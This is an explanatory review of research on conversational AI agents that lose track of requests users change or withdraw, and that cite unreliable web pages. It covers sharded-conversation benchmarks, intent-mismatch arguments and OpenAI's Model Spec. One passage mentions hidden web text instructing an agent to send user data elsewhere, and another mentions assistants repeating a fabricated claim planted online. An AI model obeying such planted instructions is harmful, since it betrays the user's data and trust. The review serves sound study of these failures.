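# How conversational AI agents misread changing requests and rely on poor sources: evidence and remedies

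## What counts as misreading a request and as relying on a poor source

A conversational AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system trained to produce text. It answers a person's messages and can take actions such as searching the web, opening pages or running code. People use such agents to look up facts and compare products, and they use "research agents" to run many searches and write long reports with citations. These agents are prone to acting on a request that the user has since added to, changed or withdrawn, and to basing answers on unreliable web pages. Researchers have mostly studied the two mistakes separately, and an agent can make either one without the other. For example, it may understand the request correctly but still cite a worthless page.

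### One turn of a searching agent

A turn is one message from the user together with the agent's reply. An agent that searches goes through roughly four steps in a turn. First, the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it when it writes a reply: the conversation so far, standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and pages fetched earlier. Second, it writes one or more search queries. Third, it opens some of the search results, which adds their text to the context. Fourth, it writes the answer, usually with links. The agent can repeat steps, and a research agent may search dozens of times before the user sees anything.

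Services differ in how much of the choice of sources they leave to the model. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union in two modes. In web-search mode, the model had full control over its queries and the pages it drew on. In the other mode, software matched each question against about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and placed the closest matches in the model's context. Both modes use retrieval, which means finding documents for a model to draw on. The compilers of a curated collection decide beforehand which sources to trust, whereas on the open web the search engine and the model make that choice anew in every turn. The curated articles in this test dated from 2011 to 2013, however, so they could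 be trustworthy but out of date.

The model itself keeps no memory between turns. The program around it resends the earlier messages with each new one, and often the earlier answers and search results too. When a user cancels an instruction, both the instruction and the cancellation stay in the context, and the model has to infer from them what still applies. Services compact long conversations by replacing older turns with a shorter summary. Since 30 October 2026, compaction has run in the background by default in the Agents API, an OpenAI toolkit for developers. If a summary kept a condition but left out its cancellation, the model could not detect the error from the context alone.

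### An invented conversation

In an invented conversation, a user asks an agent to recommend a sleep supplement that costs no more than 20 dollars a month, and the agent suggests magnesium tablets. The user then mentions that the supplement is for a parent with chronic kidney disease. In the next message, the user tells the agent to forget the price limit. In the last message, the user asks for trials only.

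The user's intent is what the user wants at a given point, including the task and its conditions. Here it changes with every message:

| After message | Kind of change | Request now in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | Recommend a sleep supplement for at most 20 dollars a month |
| 2 | reveal | The same, for a parent with kidney disease |
| 3 | withdrawal | The same, at any price |
| 4 | reveal or switch | Either a recommendation that rests on clinical trials alone, or a list of trials |

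A reveal adds a detail, such as the parent's kidney disease, which was already present when the user wrote the first message but which the agent had no way of knowing about. A revision changes a detail already given, as raising the limit to 40 dollars would have done. A switch moves to a related task and keeps some of the conditions. These three terms follow *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which illustrates them with a search for a restaurant in New York. The user may add that they are vegan (reveal), move the search to Brooklyn (revision) or ask to book a table (switch), and one message may combine several of these changes.

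Withdrawal removes a condition without replacing it. Tack and colleagues do not include it among the changes they define, and it does not fit their formal definition of revision, which keeps the number of stated conditions the same. Withdrawal may be awkward for a model because the context then contains only the old value and a remark that it no longer counts, with no new value to use as there would be after a revision.

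If the agent keeps looking for cheap products after the third message, it shows intent drift, which means that a part of the request the user has changed or withdrawn still shapes the answer or action. Forgetting the kidney disease is a different error, because the agent drops a condition that still applies. Both are ways of misreading the request. The fourth message, however, has two reasonable readings, and an agent that picks the wrong one has guessed badly but has not lost track of anything.

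### Where each failure can enter

When the agent reads the context at the fourth turn, it may carry the 20-dollar limit forward or overlook the kidney disease, which the user mentioned once, two messages earlier. It can also rely on a poor source before doing any new search. If the first answer was based on a shop's page, the text of that page may still be in the context, and the agent can use it again.

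Next, the model writes its search queries, which can misstate the request. "Cheap magnesium sleep trial" includes the price limit that no longer applies, and "magnesium sleep trial" doesn't mention the user's kidneys. Because queries are short, they can omit a condition even if the model had just taken full account of it. Their wording probably affects the quality of the sources too, since shops write their pages around phrases like "best magnesium for sleep".

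When choosing among the results, the agent may open a seller's summary of a trial instead of the trial report. This is a failure of source selection, and it can happen even when the agent understands the request perfectly. Opening a price comparison, however, would be a sign of intent drift. Finally, when writing the answer, the agent may leave out a suitable product because it costs 30 dollars, or present a result about healthy adults as one about kidney patients. The second error is misusing a good source rather than relying on a bad one.

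Errors at different steps can produce the same faulty answer. Suppose the reply to the fourth message never mentions kidneys. The agent may have overlooked the condition or dropped it when writing the query, or it may have searched properly, found no trials in such patients and failed to report that. The answer alone doesn't show which error occurred, so it matters whether a study also examines the queries and the pages the agent opened.

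### Relevant, supported, credible

Go back to the third turn, before the user asked for trials. Suppose the agent writes that a certain magnesium blend is safe for people with kidney disease, and links to a page. The page belongs to the company that sells the blend, and it contains the sentence "Our blend is safe for people with kidney disease." A user who follows the link finds the claim word for word. As a citation it is flawless, and yet it gives the user no reason to believe the claim, because nothing stands behind the sentence except the seller's wish to sell. (Damaged kidneys clear magnesium poorly, and it can build up to harmful levels, so the matter is not a trifle.)

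Relevance, support and credibility are separate tests of a source. The page is relevant to the current request because it concerns a sleep supplement and kidney patients. It also fully supports the claim, because it contains everything the answer attributes to it. But it is not credible, judged by who publishes it and that publisher's record of accuracy. A kidney charity's diet guide may be entirely credible but of no use to someone asking about sleep. A careful trial in healthy volunteers is credible and somewhat relevant, but it does not support a claim about safety in kidney disease.

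Of the three, only relevance clearly changes with the conversation. Once the user asks for only trials, the seller's page no longer fits the request, even though the page itself hasn't changed.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring scheme on a similar division. Each citation receives a mark from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria: how well the source's purpose fits the kind of question (a promotional page cited for a factual question scores low), how well the type of source suits the subject, and how faithfully the answer represents the source. A mark of 1 or 2 counts as a failure. The marks for suitability come from a table, checked by specialists, that crosses subject areas with types of publication. A personal blog, for example, may suit an everyday cooking question but not a medical one. Fidelity needs five levels because there are many possible errors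 between full support and none. An answer can drop a qualification, reverse the direction of a finding or attach a claim to a passage about something else. When the scheme was applied to real agents, 0.42% of citations failed on all three criteria, the share expected if the three kinds of failure were independent.

The scheme does not fully cover the failures discussed here. It rates types of source rather than individual publishers, so a kidney specialist's blog gets the same suitability score as a salesman's. It also measures fit against a single question with no earlier turns, so it would miss a page that suited the request two messages ago but no longer does. Still, Seo and colleagues are surely right that the standard a source must meet depends on the subject. In the invented conversation, the second message turned a shopping question into a medical one, so a page that was acceptable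 before is no longer good enough. An agent that missed that message might keep applying the laxer standard. Misreading a request could therefore lead to relying on a poor source, though this example is not evidence that it does.

People can disagree about what makes a source credible. Einarsson and colleagues distinguish edited journalism, which is bound by editorial standards, from blogs, opinion columns and advocacy sites. They grant that the latter have a legitimate place in democratic debate, and that a provider who decides which sources to trust comes close to exercising editorial control. This concern is stronger for questions about a referendum than about a sleeping aid, but an assistant can rely on a poor source in either case. In one example they give, a journalist put a fabricated claim on a personal page, and within a day mainstream AI assistants were repeating it as fact. A link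 to that page would have passed any test that checks only whether a cited source supports the claim. In their own evaluation of web-search answers, fluency and fit to the question did not predict whether experts would trust the sources.

### What developers ask of their agents

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, is a target, and OpenAI concedes in it that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*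 (2026) quotes OpenAI calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

A new part of the Spec, "Consider context carefully", applies directly to intent drift. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should weigh how useful a piece of context is against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misunderstood it. As KIberblick summarises the rest, a request made in one setting does not become a lasting preference unless the user makes it one, and a model should distinguish what the user stated from what it inferred. Preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In the invented conversation, the agent may suspect from the first message that the user is careful with money, but it must follow the user's explicit decision to lift the limit.

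*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes a discussion of how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. According to the post, a model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For "trials only", the advice seems sound enough, because the agent can list the trials and add what they imply for a recommendation, which serves both readings with little extra effort.

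Asking matters more when actions are harder to undo. Under the current Spec, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive. KIberblick cites the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. Few people would dispute that case. Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint about many of the new examples, saying that their answers are overdetermined and so teach little about difficult cases. An agent about to order the magnesium tablets would be in a similar position. The right choice is less obvious for an agent that is merely unsure whether the price limit still matters, because a question takes the user's time and a wrong guess may do very little harm.

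The previous year's text, OpenAI (2025), separated "misaligned goals", which included misunderstanding the task, from errors in carrying out a task that the model had understood. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user asks for a clean-up of the desktop and loses all the files on it. The new list of risks puts both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them apart, with some reason, because a reminder of the current request might correct a misunderstanding but would not prevent an error in execution.

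The Spec's ranking of instructions determines whether an agent should follow instructions on a web page. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's review of the February 2025 version, lists the order of authority as platform, developer, user, guideline and, at the bottom, untrusted text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision qualified this by allowing models in some cases to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided that this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The current version lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks.

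However, a source's authority to instruct the agent is separate from its credibility. A rule against obeying web pages protects the user from hidden text that instructs the agent to send their data elsewhere. The supplement seller's page contains a false assurance but no instructions, so an agent can follow the ranking of instructions exactly and still repeat the assurance.

Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its model Claude, called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the difference.

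## Simulated conversations in which the user reveals the task piece by piece

A request changes least when the user only adds details and takes nothing back. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse language models do when a simulated user reveals a task this way instead of giving it in one complete message. Every model tested did worse overall, and all but one did worse on every task. The results are evidence about how models misread requests, but not about how they judge credibility, since no model had to find or assess a source. They are also not quite evidence of intent drift, because the simulated user never changes or withdraws a condition. When a model wrongly holds on to something in these conversations, it is usually a guess it made before it had the details.

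Much of the later work on the subject builds on this study. A revised version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR (2026) named it an Outstanding Paper, pointing to the gap between most training data and the way people use the models.

### From one instruction to a conversation

The method starts with test questions that have known answers. A language model, GPT-4o, splits each question into the smallest separate pieces of information, which Laban and colleagues call shards, and rewords each one as something a person might type into a chat. The first shard must state the overall goal, the others must make sense in any order, and all the shards together must contain all the information in the original question.

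The researchers dropped instructions that yielded fewer than three pieces. They then ran each remaining instruction ten times in its original form, ten times with the pieces joined into one prompt, and ten times with the pieces joined in shuffled order. They kept an instruction only if both joined versions reached at least 80% of the original's score. Two researchers then read and edited every instruction that passed.

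One example comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 5 hours. The sharded version splits the problem into five pieces: the question of how long Jay needs, the fact that he is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the rate of melting.

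In the Full condition, the model gets the original problem in one message. In Concat, it gets the five shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In Sharded, it gets them over several turns, at most one per turn. If a model does well in Full and Concat but badly in Sharded, the multi-turn conversation must be the cause, because the model can handle both the arithmetic and the new wording.

Suppose the model in Sharded is given the rate and the target before it is told about the melting. It may answer 60/20 = 3 hours, which is correct so far. When the melting comes up, the model should discard that answer and start again from the net rate of 12, which gives 60/12 = 5 hours. If it adjusts the 3 instead, it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, that replacing them takes 24/20 = 1.2 hours, and that the total is therefore 4.2 hours. This leaves out the snowballs that melt during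 the extra 1.2 hours. The example is invented, but building on an earlier answer is one of the habits that Laban and colleagues blame for the losses.

A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that best fits the assistant's last reply, and rewords it to suit. Other calls to GPT-4o-mini classify each reply (an answer attempt, a clarifying question, a refusal and so on) and extract any answer for scoring. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. Nobody tells the model under test that more details are coming. It is scored on its best answer from any turn, which is generous because in Full it gets only one try. In a manual check of 200 simulated conversations, errors in the simulation had hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

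### A fall of 39%, or of 25 points

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a personal computer, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each model on about 600 instructions from six tasks, ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The averages below are simple means of their published scores across models.

| Task | What the model must produce | Full | Sharded |
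|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function that passes a set of tests | 72 | 51 |
| Database | A database query that returns the right records | 88 | 36 |
| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music player | 90 | 51 |
| Maths | The answer to a word problem | 87 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 22 | 14 |

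Runs of the first four tasks are scored as right or wrong, and runs of the last two are scored out of 100. The summary row covers only 13 models because the task was too long for the context windows of the other two.

Scores in Concat averaged 95.1% of those in Full. That figure is partly due to the filter, which had already removed instructions that lost more than a fifth of their score when their shards were joined. The comparison between Concat and Sharded doesn't have this problem, since both use the same shards.

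The headline figure, an average loss of 39%, is relative. It comes from dividing the Sharded score by the Full score for each model and task. GPT-4.1, for instance, keeps 77% of its maths score but only 49% of its database score, and 62% on average over the six tasks. The average share kept across all 15 models is 61%.

The paper's introduction instead reports a fall of 25 points, from 90% to 65%. That is a relative loss of 28%, so the difference in units does not explain the mismatch with the 39%. The published scores average about 66 in Full and 40 in Sharded, a difference of some 27 points. The 25-point fall is therefore roughly right, but the levels of 90 and 65 do not follow from the paper's own table. Quotations of the 39% would be clearer if they said it is a share of the Full score.

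Ten scores for the same instruction make it possible to check whether the models have become less able or merely less dependable. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. From Full to Sharded, aptitude falls by 16% on average while unreliability rises by 112%. In Sharded, a good run and a bad run of the same instruction are about 50 points apart.

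A drop in average score can reflect lower aptitude or higher unreliability. A model that solves nine of ten instructions every time and the tenth never has an average of 90. If its average drops to 60, it may now solve six instructions every time and four never, which lowers its aptitude to 60 and leaves its unreliability at zero. Or it may solve the same nine as before, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten. Then its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90. The real results look more like the second case.

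The split between aptitude and unreliability is less informative than it sounds, however. On a task scored as right or wrong, an instruction's 90th percentile is 100 if at least two of its ten runs succeed. If the chance of solving a problem falls from 95% to 50%, whatever the reason, aptitude barely changes and unreliability rises sharply. The figures therefore don't establish that randomness is the cause, though they do show that the models can still solve most of the tasks, so a user who starts again may succeed.

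Reducing randomness does not remove the effect. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in Full, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in Sharded, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Language models are not perfectly repeatable even at zero, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

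### What goes wrong in the transcripts

Laban and colleagues print one failed conversation in full. The user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Without further details, the model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and estimates the calories in each. The user then explains, one message at a time, that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a regular one, and that the regular ones have 600 and 450 calories respectively. The model adds the rolls and muffins to its list as types E and F, after the four it invented. By the end it has correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but it gives 45,000 as the answer instead of adding the two.

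The paper's main suspected explanation is that models answer too early. In code and maths, the only tasks where the timing varied enough to study, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first answer came in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the scoring. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt is always the last turn. If timing was measured as a share of each conversation's actual length, all those successes would automatically fall in the last fifth.

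They also find that answers get longer. Correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in Sharded and 668 in Full, as one would expect if the model patches old code instead of rewriting it. Long replies in general go with somewhat lower scores (35.6 for the longest fifth, 40.7 for the shortest), perhaps because they contain more assumptions that can cause errors later.

In the summary task, the user provides two documents per turn. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Models may also overlook a condition that the user mentions only once, in the middle of a conversation.

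One smaller experiment merged the shards of eight-shard instructions into fewer, larger pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with all eight. The paper concludes that how finely a user divides the information makes little difference, which slightly overstates the result. In another small experiment, two models translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and they did about as well as when they got the whole text at once. A new sentence does not change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole solution. The loss seems to depend on having to redo work, not on the number of turns as such.

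None of this shows directly that the model's own replies do the damage. A better test is to delete them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced the assistant's past replies with a placeholder and kept the user's messages. They use the term "context pollution" for the way errors in earlier replies spread into later ones, and they report that keeping those replies can lower scores on sharded maths problems. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) turns this into an inequality:

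P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U)

U stands for the user's messages and A for the assistant's earlier replies. In other words, the model would do better on average without seeing those replies. According to the same paper, omitting them in Huang and colleagues' experiment recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The inequality can't hold everywhere. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gave models a fixed conversation history written by GPT-5.5, with and without the assistant's replies. When the test was whether models respected an easily overlooked constraint, removing those replies removed the benefit of the fixed history, apparently because good replies had restated the constraint. On another kind of test, the models' own intermediate replies hurt their performance. An early reply can therefore be a useful reminder or a false start, and revealing a maths problem piece by piece encourages false starts.

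### Results on newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss was 33%, down from 39% for the 15 models of 2025, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the new comparison as one between Sharded and Concat. If the 33% is measured from Concat and the 39% from Full, the improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 2025 models lost only about 36% relative to Concat. Laban expected steeper drops when users change their minds, a case that Tack and colleagues have since simulated.

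Studies with other designs also find a loss, usually a smaller one. *TurnWise* (2026) compares chat models' performance in single-turn and multi-turn conversations and finds that GPT-5 Chat does worse over several turns. *ToolTurns* (2026) covers more recent models in conversations that involve software tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, while GPT-5.4-mini started much lower and lost only 2.1 points. Most of each model's loss came at the first follow-up. However, these follow-ups are new subtasks rather than missing pieces of the first one. The grader also did not see the tool results from earlier subtasks, which may have affected the follow-up scores, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to the conversation.

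For agents that search, the most relevant variant is *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), in which the model answers from documents that a retrieval system finds. It divides the gap between Full and Sharded into two steps:

Full − Sharded = (Full − Concat) + (Concat − Sharded)

The first step is the loss from rewording the request, and the second is the loss from spreading the pieces over several turns. Without retrieval, the second loss was only 1.5 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. With retrieval, rewording also changes the search query, so the first loss can be much larger than it was for Laban and colleagues. Searching again at each turn recovered part of that loss, but every retrieval system still ended up below its Full score. An agent can therefore do worse on piecemeal requests because fragments make poor search queries, apart from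 any tendency to stick with its first answer.

### The argument that the user's intent is missing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that scores fall, but they dispute the reason. They see answering early as a rational response to training, which rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasion. When a request is incomplete, the model assumes what a typical user would want and answers that. This fails when the actual user wanted something else but expressed it too briefly for the model to detect.

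They put the idea in the form of an equation:

P(R | C) = Σ<sub>I</sub> P(R | I) · P(I | C)

C is the context, R is a response, and the sum runs over every intent I the user might have. P(I | C), which Liu and colleagues call inference, is the probability that the model infers intent I from the context. P(R | I), which they call execution, is the probability that it then produces response R. In the snowball problem, a model that infers the question is "how long at 20 an hour" can execute perfectly and still give the wrong answer, 3.

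They reran the sharded experiment on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, running everything five times. GPT-4o-mini fell from 86.9 in Full to 53.6 in Sharded, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7 to 60.8, and GPT-5.2 from 92.7 to 48.5. (GPT-5.2's four Full scores average 91.05, so its fall was slightly smaller.) If GPT-5.2 solves any correctly understood task 92.7% of the time and never reaches the right answer from a wrong reading, a score of 48.5 means that it understood the task in 48.5/92.7, or about 52%, of the conversations. This calculation attributes the whole loss to inference only because the assumption holds execution fixed.

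Liu and colleagues then use conditional entropy, H(I | C), to measure how uncertain the intent remains to someone who has read the context. It is zero when the context fully determines the intent. They argue that it stays high in conversation because people compress what they mean, and different intents can produce the same words. What the user left out is not in the context, so no reader could recover it. The model instead predicts what the average user would want, and a larger model only gets better at that prediction. They conclude that neither scale nor better training can close the gap on its own, and that the model needs information about how the particular user tends to express things.

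As further support, they observe that weak and strong models lost nearly the same share of their score in the 2025 results, about 60%. That figure appears to be the share the models kept; the loss was about 40%, ranging from 34% to 50%. Still, the larger models of 2025 clearly lost performance too, and in the rerun GPT-5.2 scored lower in Sharded than the much older GPT-4o-mini.

### Why missing information cannot be the whole explanation

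The entropy argument describes the first turn well. Nobody could work out the answer, five hours, from only the question of when Jay will be ready, so a model that answers has to guess. But if the conversation runs its full course, the user has revealed every shard by the last turn, including the rate, the target and the melting. Concat confirms that the shards contain enough information, since models given all of them in one message keep 95% of their Full score. So H(I | C) should be close to zero by the end, yet the models still fail.

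Liu and colleagues' own remedy supports the same conclusion. They have a language model rewrite the transcript as a single complete request, which raises GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6 and recovers more than half of the loss. The rewrite cannot contain more information about the user's intent than the original transcript, unless the rewriter has learned something from elsewhere. Theirs does receive written guidelines, which another model distils from five examples of each of the four tasks. But the guidelines they print are general advice on how to read a conversation, such as collecting the user's figures, disregarding the AI's replies and finishing with the main question. They contain nothing about Jay or any other individual user's habits. The experiment has no individual users anyway, because GPT-4o-mini simulates every user from the same instructions.

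The paper comes close to conceding this point. It reports that a memory system that retrieves earlier facts barely helps, and explains that the model usually has the raw information already but fails to see how to apply it. This explanation is reasonable, but it differs from the entropy argument. If P(I | C) describes how well a given model reads the context, the equation can stand, but the claim that training cannot help no longer follows from it, because a model can learn to read better.

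Training seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to defer their answers in the middle of a conversation and to respond at the end as they would have responded to the complete request. The models learned only from their own single-turn answers. Based on results from five models, the paper judges this kind of multi-turn failure to be "largely closeable". The test sets contain only about 100 instructions per task, so the exact amount of recovery is uncertain. But the training adds no knowledge of the user, so the result is evidence against the view that the models fail because they lack necessary information.

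One weakness of the equation is that it assumes the rest of the context no longer affects the answer once the model has identified the intent. Context pollution breaks this assumption. When Laban and colleagues restated every piece in a final message while leaving the old replies in place, scores improved but still fell short of Concat. The pastry conversation is hard to classify because the model could have scored zero either by losing track of the request for a total or by identifying the request and failing to finish the sum.

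The remaining dispute is narrower than the two papers suggest. Both groups think that models guess early and that the guesses persist. Laban and colleagues' preferred term, "unreliability", describes the pattern of scores but does not explain it. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the early guesses, but do not explain why they persist after the user has supplied the facts. The experiments that remove the model's earlier replies are better evidence on that question.

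### The order of the pieces and the silent user

Liu and colleagues also object to the original experiment's design. They write that Laban and colleagues revealed the shards in random order, which meant that a user might modify something before defining it. In their own rerun, they put the shards in a logical order. The conference version of the original paper contradicts the claim that the order was random. The simulated user chooses each shard to fit the conversation and is told to pick the most basic and relevant one. The filter had also removed instructions that became much harder when shuffled.

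GPT-4o-mini appears in both sets of results, which allows a rough check on how much order matters. Its Full scores on the four shared tasks were almost identical, at about 87. Its Sharded average was 50.4 with the original procedure and 53.6 with the logical sequence. This suggests that better ordering would recover perhaps 3 of the 36 points lost between Full and Sharded, though the rerun left out some instructions and used fewer runs. Scores rose 12 points on database queries and fell 7 on commands to other software, so order may matter more for some tasks than for others.

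The simulated user's passivity is a more serious problem. GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user, is told to be lazy and in a hurry, to make statements, never to ask questions and to volunteer as little as possible. Most people would have objected when Llama started counting the calories in imaginary croissants, but this user went on to the next fact. Liu and colleagues argue that the model can take such silence for agreement, and one of the rules their system derived is that a user who has not approved a solution is not satisfied with it. Laban and colleagues noticed that the simulator only rarely corrected the assistant. A sharded conversation therefore measures how well a model recovers without being told that it has gone wrong, and a user who complains promptly should see fewer failures.

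Laban and colleagues nevertheless believe that their figures understate the problem. Their simulated user states the goal at the start, eventually supplies every detail and never gives up. Real people are less thorough. In a study the paper cites, participants who had to pass on a complete task through a chat conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. This is a fair reason to expect more failures with real users, but the simulation also leaves out corrections, which could reduce failures, and it cannot show which effect is larger.

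Huang and colleagues object more broadly that a single instruction cut into pieces is only one kind of conversation. In the chat logs they studied, 36.4% of user turns could be answered without any of the preceding messages, so the model had no earlier guess to build on in those turns. Deleting the assistant's replies from these real conversations modestly lowered the quality of answers in their main comparison, although it had helped with sharded maths. People often refer back to what the assistant wrote, for instance to complain that the second reference in its list is wrong, and the model then needs the list to respond.

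## Simulated conversations in which the user changes, withdraws or switches the request

When a user only adds details, every earlier message remains true, but after a correction or withdrawal, part of the context is false and the model has to work out which part. Four benchmarks published in 2026 simulate users who change their requests in this way. They provide evidence about how agents misread requests, but not about how agents judge the credibility of sources, because even the tasks that involve searching are scored only on whether the agent gets the right result.

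### Building a conversation backwards

If a simulated user can change their mind freely, the experimenter has to work out a new correct answer for every conversation. Tack and colleagues avoid this by taking a test question with a known answer, making it the user's final request, and inventing a history that leads up to it. They score only the reply to that final request, so they can use the original answer whatever the user asked for earlier.

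They represent the user's intent at turn t as a task plus conditions:

I<sub>t</sub> = (f<sub>t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub><sup>rev</sup>, y<sub>t</sub>)

Here f is the task, C is the set of conditions, C<sup>rev</sup> is the set of conditions the user has revealed so far, and y is the correct answer. A reveal adds to C<sup>rev</sup>, a revision changes a value in it, and a switch changes f.

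One of the search questions asks for the name of an ancient village in a National Historic Landmark that dates to A.D. 1350. The landmark has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet and lies 34 to 36 miles from the airport at Santa Fe. The language model GPT 5.1 splits the question into the task (name the village) and these three conditions. To prepare a revision, it replaces one value with a plausible wrong one, such as 1400 for 1350. To prepare a switch, it invents an earlier task, such as finding the length of the landmark's trail, that shares some of the conditions and leads naturally to the real task.

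A program then puts the parts in order. The user might start with the trail, move on to the name of the village, date the landmark to 1400, correct the date to 1350 and mention the airport last. A wrong value has to appear before its correction, and the user has to finish specifying one task before switching to another. GPT 5.1 also checks that the conditions invented for an earlier task don't alter the answer to the final one.

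Most of the user's messages come from templates with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that". A language model reworded the messages to sound more natural only for the search questions. The changes are therefore fairly easy to notice, probably easier than many that real users make in passing.

### Switches are the weak point

In the main test, the user makes two reveals, two revisions and two switches over seven turns. Tack and colleagues ran nine models on 200 school maths problems, 100 database questions, 100 search questions and 50 repairs to real software projects. In maths, every model lost 16 to 23% of its single-turn score. GPT 5.5 fell from 198 correct answers (99.0%) to 161 (80.5%).

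They also tested GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.1 with each type of change separately. These are the scores of GPT 5.5, in percent:

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single turn) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
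| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Switches are clearly the most harmful in maths and on database questions. When users revise a request, they tell the model exactly which value to discard. After a switch, the model has to drop the old question and work out which of its facts still matter. Models did better when the test came immediately after a switch than when further reveals or revisions came in between. Tack and colleagues conclude that models can usually pick up the new task but have trouble combining what the user said before the switch with what changed after it.

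A separate experiment tested how well GPT 5.1 kept track of the user's request. After each turn of a maths conversation, GPT 5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted, and another model compared the statement with the actual request. The statements were correct 98% of the time with two reveals, 96% with two revisions, 89% with one switch and 82% with two switches. GPT 5.1's accuracy on the problems themselves was 97.0% with two reveals, 96.5% with two revisions and 87.0% with two switches. The figures are close enough to suggest that most of the wrong answers began with a misreading. With two switches, however, the model solved more problems than one would expect from its descriptions, so either it can answer correctly after a poor description or the judging model was too strict. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task.

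In maths, GPT 5.1 scored lower when the user made more changes, but not when the conversation merely got longer. It scored 87.0 in four-turn conversations with one change of each type. When the user added three turns that only repeated earlier content, it scored 87.5. When the user made three more changes instead, it scored 82.0. Reasoning before each reply made little difference. With six changes, GPT 5.1 scored 83.0 in maths without reasoning and 82.0 with it; on database questions, the scores were 64 and 66.

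Difficulty seems to matter. Some of the database questions come with a hint that supplies specialist knowledge. Withholding the hint reduced GPT 5.5's score by 3.6% when the request was made in a single turn and by 9.0% in conversations where the request changed. A model that appears to follow changing requests well on easy problems may therefore lose track of them on hard ones.

### Zeros in the coding results

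After six changes, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on the coding tasks, down from 72, 84 and 56 respectively. The limit of 100 tool calls per turn is a more likely cause than confusion about the request, since confused models would probably still have completed a few of the 50 repairs. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their calls, mostly on reading and searching through the code. Fewer than 4 calls in 100 ran or edited anything.

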